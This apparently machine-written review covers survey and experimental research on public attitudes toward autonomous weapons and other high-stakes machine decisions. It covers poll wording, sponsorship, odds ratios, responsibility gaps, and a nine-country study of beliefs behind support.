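# What Shapes Public Judgments About Delegating Lethal and High-Stakes Decisions to Machines

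## What is being judged, and how researchers measure it

Since the early 2010s, social scientists have studied what ordinary people think about handing grave decisions to machines. Much of this research concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. The rest covers decisions in courts, hospitals, cars and public offices. Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and campaigners for a ban cite public opposition as one of their main arguments.

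In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka presented 999 Americans with a scenario for *Algorithmic Aversion?* in which a commander has intelligence that insurgents are training in a village and can attack them with either of two drones. A remote pilot chooses the target for one drone. A computer program chooses it for the other, and nobody has any further say once that drone is active. Either drone may kill civilians by mistake. Participants who answered "neither" then had to pick one, so the answers show which drone people preferred but not whether they approved of the strike.

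Someone who prefers a human pilot to a machine may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether it is ever acceptable for a machine to decide whom to kill. The second is whether the machine decided rightly in a particular case. The third is who is to blame if it killed the wrong people, whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the machine itself.

People's answers can differ depending on whether they are asked about wrongness, blame, responsibility or preference. In an experiment for *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants rated how wrong an act was and how much blame the agent deserved when the agent was a person, a company or a robot. Wrongness ratings hardly differed between the robot and the other agents, but participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the person in three of the four conditions. In a supplementary survey by Rosendorf and colleagues,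 most respondents thought it harder to hold someone responsible for deaths from the autonomous drone, but that belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

### Degrees of delegation

Between a machine that advises and a machine that kills unasked there are intermediate arrangements.

| Degree | The person's part | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, with the program's output in hand | Software flags possible targets for a later air strike | A judge reads a risk score before setting bail |
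| Human approval ("human in the loop") | Must approve before the machine acts | An operator confirms a target that a drone has found | A doctor signs off an automated diagnosis before treatment starts |
| Human supervision ("human on the loop") | Watches, and can stop the machine | A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches | A driver monitors a car that steers itself |
| Full autonomy | Has no further part after activation | A munition searches for enemy radar and dives on it | A program stops a benefit payment and no official looks at the case |

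Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the Pentagon's three categories to this vocabulary. A semi-autonomous weapon, which roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is close to a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon needs no operator after activation. But the official definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes supervised weapons, because they can attack without further input even though an operator could override them. A pollster who asks about weapons that act "without human intervention" is probably describing only the bottom row of the table.

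The hardware does not settle the matter either. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of orders could move the same aircraft down a row. The scope of an approval can also be ambiguous. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive twenty minutes later. It is unclear whether the approval covers each tank the drones then hunt down.

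American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. On Horowitz's reading, a missile that picks its own target and that nobody can recall still involves human judgment, because a commander authorised the attack and an operator launched the weapon. Many survey respondents would presumably say that the machine made the decision. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the official wording may change again.

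A decision is high-stakes if a mistake could take away someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood and would be hard to undo. Missile strikes, prison sentences and cancer diagnoses all qualify. Much military software does not make such decisions, at least not directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 on how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, three of them lethal. The mildest was analysing satellite images to find supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

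Only that last item mentions human intervention. The item that the researchers class as lethal with a human in the loop describes AI systems that suggest attack options during combat, so respondents had to infer that a person would approve the attack. Such wording matters in research on how much control people want to keep.

### Kinds of objection, and some terms

Some objections to machine decisions are contingent, meaning that better technology could answer them. One participant in the drone study wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." Other objections are non-contingent and would remain however well the machine performed, such as another participant's view that killing "needs to be done by human hands". If contingent objections dominate, opposition should soften as weapons become more accurate. A non-contingent objection need not be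 absolute. Someone may think that letting a machine choose whom to kill is always a wrong, but still accept that wrong to save enough lives.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) show in *Morally opposed?* that contingent objections can be as moral as non-contingent ones, so the label "moral" does not distinguish the two. They sort attitudes by the strength of a person's moral conviction and by whether the person cares about the weapon's inherent character or its results, which gives four categories of reasoning. For example, a person with complete moral conviction that armies must spare civilians could come to favour an autonomous weapon because it spares more of them.

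A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. For example, a drone might bomb a clinic for reasons that neither its commander nor its programmer could have foreseen. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, sets out the best-known argument from such cases, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made popular. It starts from the premise that we may wage war only if we can justly hold someone morally responsible for the enemy deaths we cause. With an autonomous weapon, neither the programmer nor the commander qualifies, because they could not control or foresee what it chose. The weapon cannot be held responsible either, because it is not a moral agent, so nobody may use it.

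Critics dispute the middle step of this argument. They reply that programmers and commanders are responsible for harm they failed to take proper care to prevent, just as officers are responsible for the soldiers under them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any responsibility gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, which could presumably choose otherwise. Better rules could then meet Sparrow's objection, which on his own view holds whatever the rules are. Surveys can establish whether people perceive a gap and whether it affects their judgments, but not which view is correct.

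*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm that performs as well or better. A patient shows it by insisting on a doctor after learning that a program diagnoses the disease more accurately. In another supplementary survey for Rosendorf and colleagues, Americans expected the autonomous drone to misidentify targets more often than the piloted one. Someone who believes this and chooses the piloted drone is choosing what looks like the safer weapon, not showing algorithm aversion. To isolate aversion, researchers have to fix the error rates and make sure participants believe them.

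*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits such as intention, feeling or responsibility to a machine, for example by saying that a drone "wanted" to hit a school. It matters especially for blame, because people seldom resent something they see as a mere tool.

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by how someone describes a question or situation. For example, Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) note that a person who approves of hiring algorithms as fair and accurate may turn against them after hearing moral arguments that they are biased. The researchers also warn that moral arguments may persuade people but make them less willing to compromise. In this literature, "framing" covers both changes in wording, such as calling a weapon a "killer robot", and changes in the facts given, such as telling respondents that it kills fewer civilians. When the facts change, a change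 of mind is not a sign of confusion, because respondents are judging a different weapon.

### What each kind of study can show

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 works on public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. The reviewers complain that writers use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, though a patient may accept a diagnostic program without trusting it, or trust it because they trust the hospital.

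A poll with a sound sample estimates how many people in a population hold a view at a given time, but it gives little idea why they hold it. When pollsters ask about autonomous weapons without giving context or an alternative, some of the opposition they record may be opposition to war in general.

In a correlational survey, researchers measure several attitudes in the same people and look for those that go together. Jungherr and colleagues found that respondents who saw AI as beneficial to society were also more supportive of its military use. This helps describe who supports military AI, but it does not show that convincing sceptics of AI's benefits would change their minds about drones, because something else, such as a general liking for new technology, could produce both attitudes. In international surveys, a score of five out of seven may also mean something different in Taiwan than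 in Spain. Jungherr and colleagues tested for this and found that average scores were comparable across countries only when lethal and non-lethal uses were on separate scales.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different wordings or scenarios, so they can attribute a difference in the answers to the change in the text. Rosendorf and colleagues randomly varied the drones' error rates, but they could not randomly assign concern for human dignity. They measured that concern with a questionnaire a month later and correlated it with respondents' earlier choice. Their article therefore provides causal evidence about errors but only correlational evidence about dignity.

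The results also depend on which scenarios the researchers write. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found most Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the hypothetical cases in a later experiment by Horowitz all favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. Horowitz granted that no version made them definitively worse, explaining that Carpenter's own work had already shown the baseline opposition. Both have a point, because an experiment of that design can show that opposition weakens under favourable conditions, but not how much it would strengthen under unfavourable ones.

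A conjoint experiment extends the method to many features at once. Respondents choose between pairs of imaginary weapons, judges or cars whose features, such as accuracy, cost and degree of human control, vary at random. Researchers then estimate how much each feature affects the choice on average. This design is well suited to measuring trade-offs, such as how many extra civilian deaths people would tolerate to keep a human in control. However, the averages depend on the mix of features shown, and respondents can strongly prefer human control to full autonomy while disliking every weapon in the set.

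All of these methods collect opinions about situations that respondents will probably never face. In an incentivised laboratory experiment, participants make a real choice that affects their pay. For example, they might choose between their own forecast and a program's, and earn more if the one they pick is accurate. Unlike in a questionnaire, distrusting the program can lose them money. But the stakes are only a few dollars, and it is unclear whether someone who lets a program forecast for money would also let one choose bombing targets.

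### Reading an odds ratio

Many of the experiments report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. Odds are the number of people who chose something divided by the number who did not. In the drone study, 7% of participants who received no information about error rates preferred the autonomous drone, so the odds were 7 to 93, or about 0.075. A piece of news with an odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 0.15, raising the share to about 13%. If the starting share were 50%, the same odds ratio would raise it to about 67%.

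Larger odds ratios are easier to misread. An odds ratio of 10 raises 7% to about 43%, not 70%, and raises 50% to 91%, so readers need the starting percentage to tell how many people changed their minds. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the choice became less likely. When the predictor is a scale, the ratio applies to each step and compounds, so a ratio of 1.04 per percentage point of risk comes to about 2.2 over twenty points.

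### Three senses of legitimacy

Researchers often want to draw conclusions about political legitimacy from these numbers. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, as when a parliament debates autonomous drones in public and votes to allow them. Throughput legitimacy depends on how officials reach and carry out a decision, for instance whether officers follow the rules, keep records and answer for a strike afterwards. Output legitimacy depends on what the decision achieves, such as fewer civilian deaths. A strike can do well on one kind of legitimacy and badly on another. For example, a secret programme that no legislature approved might still have an excellent safety record.

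Legitimacy in any of these senses can mean either that a decision has rightful standing or that people believe it does. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) is about public belief, and cites Christina Pan and coauthors, who call legitimacy "a sociological phenomenon". Questionnaires can measure such beliefs. Experiments on error rates mostly concern output legitimacy, and questions about accountable officers mostly concern throughput legitimacy. Input legitimacy is harder to measure because answering a poll is a very limited way of taking part in a decision. Campaigns nevertheless present polls as evidence of the "dictates of public conscience" to which the Martens Clause in the laws of war appeals.

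## Opinion polls on weapons that choose their own targets

In a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon barred the use of the company's AI model, Claude, because Anthropic refused to permit its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Rocco, 2026, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). Two organisations each hired the pollster Morning Consult to survey Americans about military AI during the dispute.

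The later of the two polls is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for which Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults between 6 and 8 March. Of these, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems", while 11% disagreed and 14% were not sure. Asked next whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill in war, "without a human making the final decision", 29% were in favour, 57% against and 14% not sure. Morning Consult also asked, in two slightly different ways, whether a human operator should have to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill, and nearly three-quarters said yes each time.

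Support for human control differs by 18 points between the first two questions, although they look like opposites. Part of the gap may come from a known tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which would have raised both the 75% and the 29%. Those shares add up to 104%, so at least 4% of respondents must have agreed both times. The answer scale also suited the second question poorly, because respondents had to "agree" or "disagree" with something that began "Do you believe".

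They were not necessarily contradicting themselves. Someone who agrees with Horowitz that a commander exercises judgment by ordering the launch could want human judgment and still let the weapon pick its target. The word "ever" may also have made people think of exceptions, such as shooting down a missile that arrives too fast for an operator to react.

The other poll appears in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February, and 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, 13% opposed even research, and about 17% took none of these positions.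 Republicans were more willing to deploy than Democrats (35% against 16%), but research without deployment was the most common choice in both parties.

In the same poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. "Not yet" suggests an objection that better technology could remove, unlike "always" in the question about final decisions. At least 54% of respondents endorsed both positions, since 79% and 75% add up to 154%. Neither figure alone can therefore show how many people would change their minds if AI became more reliable.

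Many respondents probably formed these opinions on the spot. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic, and only 12% had heard a lot.

Later polls in 2026 asked about AI more broadly. In an Economist/YouGov survey of 1,559 adult citizens on 25–27 July, 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did (YouGov, 2026). Respondents could have been thinking of hiring or medical care as easily as air strikes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The public evidently distrusts machines acting alone but fears the people who control them more.

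### Surveys from 2013 to 2021

YouGov put Carpenter's survey questions to 1,000 Americans in 2013, the year a coalition of activist groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carpenter reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. Nearly 40% of all respondents chose "strongly opposed". On a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

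Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Opponents most often wrote that machines cannot match human judgment of a situation, while supporters most often hoped the weapons would protect American troops. Some who had ticked "not sure" leaned towards caution. One admitted knowing too little about the subject but added, "It sounds like something I would oppose." Carpenter concluded from a preliminary reading of about half the comments that the 55% might understate opposition.

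Military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the military were more opposed than other respondents, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. The active-duty figure is uncertain because so few troops would have been surveyed. About one American adult in 200 was on active duty at the time, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only five or six. The finding for veterans and military families is based on many more people.

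The largest series of polls comes from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed its online panels in January 2017, in November and December 2018, and between November 2020 and January 2021. In the first round, support was highest in India (60%), China (47%) and the United States (34%), according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Among Americans, 45% of men and 23% of women were in favour. This gender difference was not consistent across surveys, since Carpenter had found men slightly more likely than women to be opposed.

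Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults for the second round, reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019). Overall, 61% were opposed, 22% in favour and 17% not sure. Opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), followed by South Korea and Hungary (74% each). India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, by 50% to 37%, and Israelis were evenly split at 41% each. In the United States, 52% were opposed and 24% in favour.

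The third round surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries and found almost the same totals, with 61% opposed and 21% in favour (Ipsos, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). Support in India had risen to 56%. All three rounds took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few respondents could have had much experience of capable AI.

In the last two rounds, Ipsos let opponents choose more than one concern from a list. Their choices hardly changed between the two rounds.

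| Concern chosen by opponents | 2018 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines should not be allowed to kill | 66% | 66% |
| The weapons would be unaccountable | 54% | 53% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 42% |
| They would be illegal | 21% | 24% |

The first concern does not depend on how well the weapons work, but the third does. The percentages cover only opponents, so the 66% in 2018 is about 40% of everyone surveyed. Respondents could tick both concerns, so the table doesn't show how many people would still object if the technical failures were fixed. Ticking a ready-made phrase is also easier than producing one, and Carpenter's respondents, who had to write their own reasons, wrote mostly about what machines cannot do.

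### How the questions differ

All these polls are often cited as evidence on a single issue, but respondents were judging different things.

Ipsos began its question by telling respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. It then described them as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" and contrasted them with existing drones, whose targets humans choose. This definition is unusually clear, but the opening suggested that a respected international body saw a moral problem, which may have encouraged respondents to see one too.

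The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used a different question in October 2019, when it commissioned YouGov to poll ten European countries. Human Rights Watch (2019), which co-founded the campaign, reported that 73% of respondents wanted their country to "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems", 13% did not, and 14% were unsure or gave no answer. In the six countries that had also been in the 2018 Ipsos poll, support for working towards a ban averaged 75%, while opposition to using the weapons had averaged 67%. The difference was largest in Italy, where 58% had opposed using the weapons and 75% supported working towards a ban. Only in Germany was support for working towards a ban lower than opposition to use had been.

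An international ban would also bind a country's rivals, so someone who wanted their own army to have autonomous weapons if others had them could reasonably prefer that nobody had them. This explanation is more plausible than a sudden change of opinion within a year, which is unlikely.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation also asks about a treaty, but first gives respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides. For its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program surveyed 1,202 Americans between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Majorities of 60–64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty that would ban the development of such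 weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. People can evidently still support a ban after hearing the case against it, at least when they also hear the case for it.

Other pollsters use much broader terms. Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025), in *National Defense Survey*, asked 2,507 American citizens in October and November 2025, partly by telephone, about integrating AI further into military systems, which could mean anything from maintenance schedules to missiles. 24% called it a bad idea and 27% a good one, while 47% said it was too soon to say. Opinion was also divided in August 2018, when Brookings surveyed 2,000 American internet users about AI for warfare. A few months later, Ipsos found Americans opposed to autonomous weapons by about two to one.

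| Survey | Fieldwork | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, in openDemocracy | 2013, United States | Letting machines make lethal targeting decisions | 55% against, 26% for, 18% not sure |
| Ipsos | Nov–Dec 2018, 26 countries | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 61% against, 22% for, 17% not sure |
| YouGov, in Human Rights Watch | Oct 2019, ten European countries | Whether their country should work towards a ban | 73% yes, 13% no, 14% unsure or no answer |
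| Program for Public Consultation | Jul–Aug 2025, United States | A treaty against developing the weapons, after hearing both sides | 74% in favour |
| Anderson and colleagues | Oct–Nov 2025, United States | Integrating AI further into military systems | 24% bad idea, 27% good idea, 47% too soon to say |
| ITIF | 25 Feb 2026, United States | Whether to research or deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% deploy, 49% research only, 13% no research |
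| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 Mar 2026, United States | Whether AI weapons should ever decide alone to kill | 57% no, 29% yes, 14% not sure |

Poll answers depend a good deal on whether the question separates developing a weapon from using it. In the ITIF poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons, to understand them and to defend against enemies who have them, even if it chose not to deploy them. When people are asked only whether they support "developing" such weapons, the large group who want research but no deployment have to answer yes or no. That may help explain a closer result from Gallup in April and May 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that in that poll 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% were in favour, but a majority were in favour when asked to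 suppose that another country was building them.

The way pollsters treat undecided people can also change a headline. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that 62% of respondents in the third Ipsos round were opposed, but also that 75% of those "with a firm opinion" were, a figure that leaves out the 17% who were unsure. Counting undecided people can make opposition look weaker, as in Japan, one of four countries without a majority against the weapons in 2018. Only 48% of Japanese respondents were opposed, but only 14% were in favour, a smaller share than in Canada or Sweden, where clear majorities were opposed. Most of the rest had no view either way.

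### Is opposition growing?

After the second Ipsos poll on weapons that choose their own targets, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that public sentiment was "hardening". Ipsos reported that opposition had risen from 56% to 61% since January 2017.

The increase was not produced by the change in countries surveyed between the two rounds. Ipsos added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018, but the 23 countries that Human Rights Watch lists as common to both rounds also average 61% in the 2018 results.

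A change in wording is harder to rule out as a cause of the five-point rise. Human Rights Watch said in 2019 that the second poll "slightly revises the question" used in the first, but Ipsos contradicted this in 2021, stating that respondents in all three rounds saw the same text. If the wording did change, nobody can say how much of the rise it caused.

Changes also varied widely between countries. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together accounted for about two of the five points. It fell by 10 points in Russia. Opposition in China may really have risen from 36% to 60% in less than two years, but a change in who joined the panel or how the question was translated could have produced the same result. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports that by the third round, opposition had fallen to 53% in China and risen from 41% to 53% in Israel.

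Ipsos recruits from online panels rather than sampling the whole population at random. In the 2018 round, it considered the samples from 16 of the 26 countries representative of people in the age range surveyed. The samples from the other ten, including India, China, Russia and Turkey, were wealthier and better connected than the general population. The high support in India is therefore weak evidence of what rural or poorer Indians think. National samples were also small, often about 500 people, and Ipsos estimated the uncertainty for a sample of that size at plus or minus 6.5 percentage points after allowing for weighting.

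The overall percentage is close to a simple average of the countries, with Hungary counting about as much as India, so it is not an estimate of world opinion either. Weighting the countries by population would lower the reported opposition, mainly because of India.

Opposition stayed at 61% between the second and third rounds. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Ipsos raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74 and older people were more opposed, so the change would probably have raised the total slightly if opinions had stayed the same. In its 2021 release, Human Rights Watch fairly said only that opposition "has not diminished".

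The United States has enough surveys to make a rough series. The share opposed was 55% in Carpenter's survey, about 45% in the first Ipsos round, 52% in the second and 55% in the third. In 2026, 57% said no to the question from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The questions differ too much for changes of a few points to show a trend. Still, a decade of progress in AI does not appear to have transformed opinion in either direction.

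When the Program for Public Consultation repeated a question, support for a treaty fell instead, from 81% in March 2024 to 74% in the summer of 2025. The later figure has a margin of error of about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop if the earlier survey was of similar size. But respondents came from several online panels that people choose to join, and two surveys cannot show whether support will keep falling.

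Ipsos polled 20,025 people in 27 countries on the subject again in September and October 2024, this time for the organisation Lex International. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Russia and Saudi Arabia were no longer included. Comparing the new average with the earlier ones would again require using only the countries common to both polls.

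### Who paid for the polls

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the second and third Ipsos rounds and the European YouGov poll, and used them to lobby. Human Rights Watch published the YouGov results as a meeting on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva, and pointed out that none of the ten governments was working for a new treaty.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigns on the issue. Shortly before the group released its poll, its president and one of its vice-presidents signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

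Some sponsors on the other side of the debate have an interest in stronger armed forces or faster adoption of AI. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, which paid for the survey by Anderson and colleagues, promotes "peace through strength". The advisory board for the Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) includes a senior counselor at Palantir, which sells software to the military, and the head of the Aerospace Industries Association. Gallup partnered with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in AI (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

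Campaigners' polls have produced results similar to those of other polls that asked similar questions, so there is little sign that campaigners got their majorities by choosing a sympathetic pollster. The campaign's Ipsos polls found 52% and then 55% of Americans opposed, and Carpenter's academic survey also found 55%. ITIF, which is not part of the campaign, found more support for a human final decision than Americans for Responsible Innovation found for human judgment.

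Sponsors influence what pollsters ask and choose which answers to publicise. Campaigners ask about weapons that act without human intervention, and find majorities against them. The Reagan Foundation's pollsters asked about AI in the military generally, and support rose from 27% to 38% after they told respondents that military experts saw it as an advantage over China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement included the 75% who wanted human judgment but not the 57% who said that AI weapons should never decide alone. Human Rights Watch opened its account of the 2018 Ipsos poll by saying that most respondents opposed the "development" of autonomous weapons, but Ipsos had asked about their use in war. Many of the Americans in ITIF's later poll made that distinction, opposing deployment but wanting the research to go ahead.

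## Surveys of the beliefs behind support and opposition

Americans who want research on AI-controlled weapons but no deployment do not object to all military AI. Jungherr and colleagues examined how far people draw such distinctions, and which beliefs go with them, in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The researchers chose the three uses in each group so that the machine's role in the decision would increase from advice to full autonomy.

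| Use of AI | Lethal | Researchers' category | Average of nine countries | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | Decision support | 5.27 | Finland 5.04, China 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | Human in the loop | 5.15 | UK 4.94, China 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Autonomous | 5.10 | UK 4.71, China 5.52 |
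| Identifying targets for future air strikes | Yes | Decision support | 5.05 | UK 4.67, China 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Human in the loop | 4.92 | UK 4.45, China 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Autonomous | 4.51 | UK 3.89, Taiwan 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system was rated lowest in all nine countries. Among the lethal uses, the average rating was about 0.4 points lower for the autonomous example than for the human-in-the-loop one. Among the non-lethal uses, the drop was less than 0.1 points, although respondents were not told that the drones that disrupt communications fly unsupervised.

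Average support was above 3.5 everywhere, which the article calls the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The correction changes the result only for the United Kingdom, where average support for the autonomous lethal system was 3.89, just on the disapproving side. Germany (4.15) and Finland (4.22) were slightly above the midpoint.

Even so, these ratings look much more favorable to autonomous weapons than the polls in which majorities opposed them. Wording probably explains some of the difference. Respondents read about a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which suggests an army protecting itself, with no civilians nearby.

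Missing answers may be another part of the explanation. About a third of French respondents did not rate the autonomous lethal system, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". Across the nine countries, women, older people, less educated people and those with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. The averages exclude these people and so probably overstate acceptance.

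Many respondents also seem to have approved of the system while objecting to machines making life-and-death decisions without human control. On another seven-point scale, average agreement that machines should never make such decisions ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Taiwanese respondents' average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable was 5.36, yet they rated the appropriateness of the autonomous defence system at 5.06 on average. Some may have made an exception for self-defence, and others may not have noticed that the two questions were about the same kind of weapon.

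### Which beliefs go with support

Jungherr and colleagues measured several beliefs on seven-point scales to find out what distinguishes supporters from opponents. They then used regression to estimate how support varies with one belief among people who are alike in the other measured respects. Each coefficient below is the expected change in support per extra point of belief.

| Belief | All six uses together | Autonomous lethal system only |
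|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Military force is legitimate and useful (hawkishness) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The international order works | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lethal autonomy is wrong in principle | −0.01 | −0.13 |

If two people differ only in how beneficial they think AI is, and one scores 6 and the other 2, the model predicts that the more optimistic one will rate military AI 1.8 points higher. A four-point difference in principled opposition would hardly change the rating of the six uses. This is plausible because someone can abhor killer robots without objecting to software that analyzes satellite images.

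Principled opposition does matter for the autonomous lethal system. To compare beliefs, the researchers also measured each one in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores are spread. On that measure, the coefficient for principled opposition is −0.02 for all six uses and −0.17 for the autonomous lethal system alone. The coefficient for perceived AI benefits is 0.74 for the same system, so perceived benefits still predict acceptance better than principled opposition does.

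A drop of 0.17 points on a seven-point scale is small, given that the questions about principle nearly restate the question about the system. Jungherr and colleagues point out that they described a defensive weapon, and expect that an offensive one would have produced a stronger link. Their conclusion that objections to "killer robots" do not spread to military AI in general is well supported. The figures are weaker evidence that such objections have little effect on support even for autonomous weapons, because the researchers asked only about a defensive one.

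Horowitz had earlier warned in Duck of Minerva that people who oppose all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, though not because they are autonomous. The nine-country survey suggests that this happens, since less hawkish respondents were less supportive of military AI. But hawkishness made only about half as much difference to support for the autonomous lethal system as it did to support for the six uses together, so a general dislike of military force cannot explain why that system had the least support.

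Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with "smart toasters" may shape views of military AI more than fear of killer robots does, but they did not measure respondents' experience with any device. On benefits, they asked respondents whether AI would bring economic growth, help governments manage crises, help parties communicate with voters and help humanity face existential threats. Someone could agree with most of these because they have confidence in government. Biały and colleagues found in their review that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. The nine-country model does not directly measure respondents' trust in their own armed forces.

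Cause and effect could also run the other way. A person impressed by the drones defending Ukraine might conclude that AI is useful in general. Respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey cannot show which opinion came first. The measured beliefs, together with age, gender and education, account for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the autonomous lethal system.

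### Why people who fear AI are more supportive

Among people who saw AI as equally beneficial, those more worried about unemployment, manipulated elections, loss of control and threats to humanity were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the autonomous lethal system. Before the survey, the researchers had publicly registered the opposite prediction, that people who saw AI as risky would be less willing to let armies use it.

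Jungherr and colleagues offer three explanations. One is the logic of an arms race. If AI is dangerous and rival states are going to have it, doing without it looks reckless. *Adopting AI* (2023) provides some indirect support. It reports American surveys from 2018 and 2020 in which average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03 in general but 2.31 when the situation was highly important for national security. However, arms-race thinking should be most common among people who think the international order is failing, and in the nine-country survey those people supported military AI less than others did. Distrust of the major powers made almost no difference overall.

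Alternatively, a high risk score may only mean that someone thinks AI is powerful. That person could expect both great benefits and great harm from AI, and could want the army to have it because of the same power that makes them fear it.

The researchers also suggest that people who know more about AI are more aware of both its benefits and its risks. But knowledge does not reliably lead to support. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 16% somewhat opposed it, and only 8% were in favour. These respondents work on AI and presumably see some good in it, so their opposition is some evidence against the idea that familiarity or optimism makes people accept such weapons. However, judging what colleagues should work on is more personal than judging what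 an army should buy.

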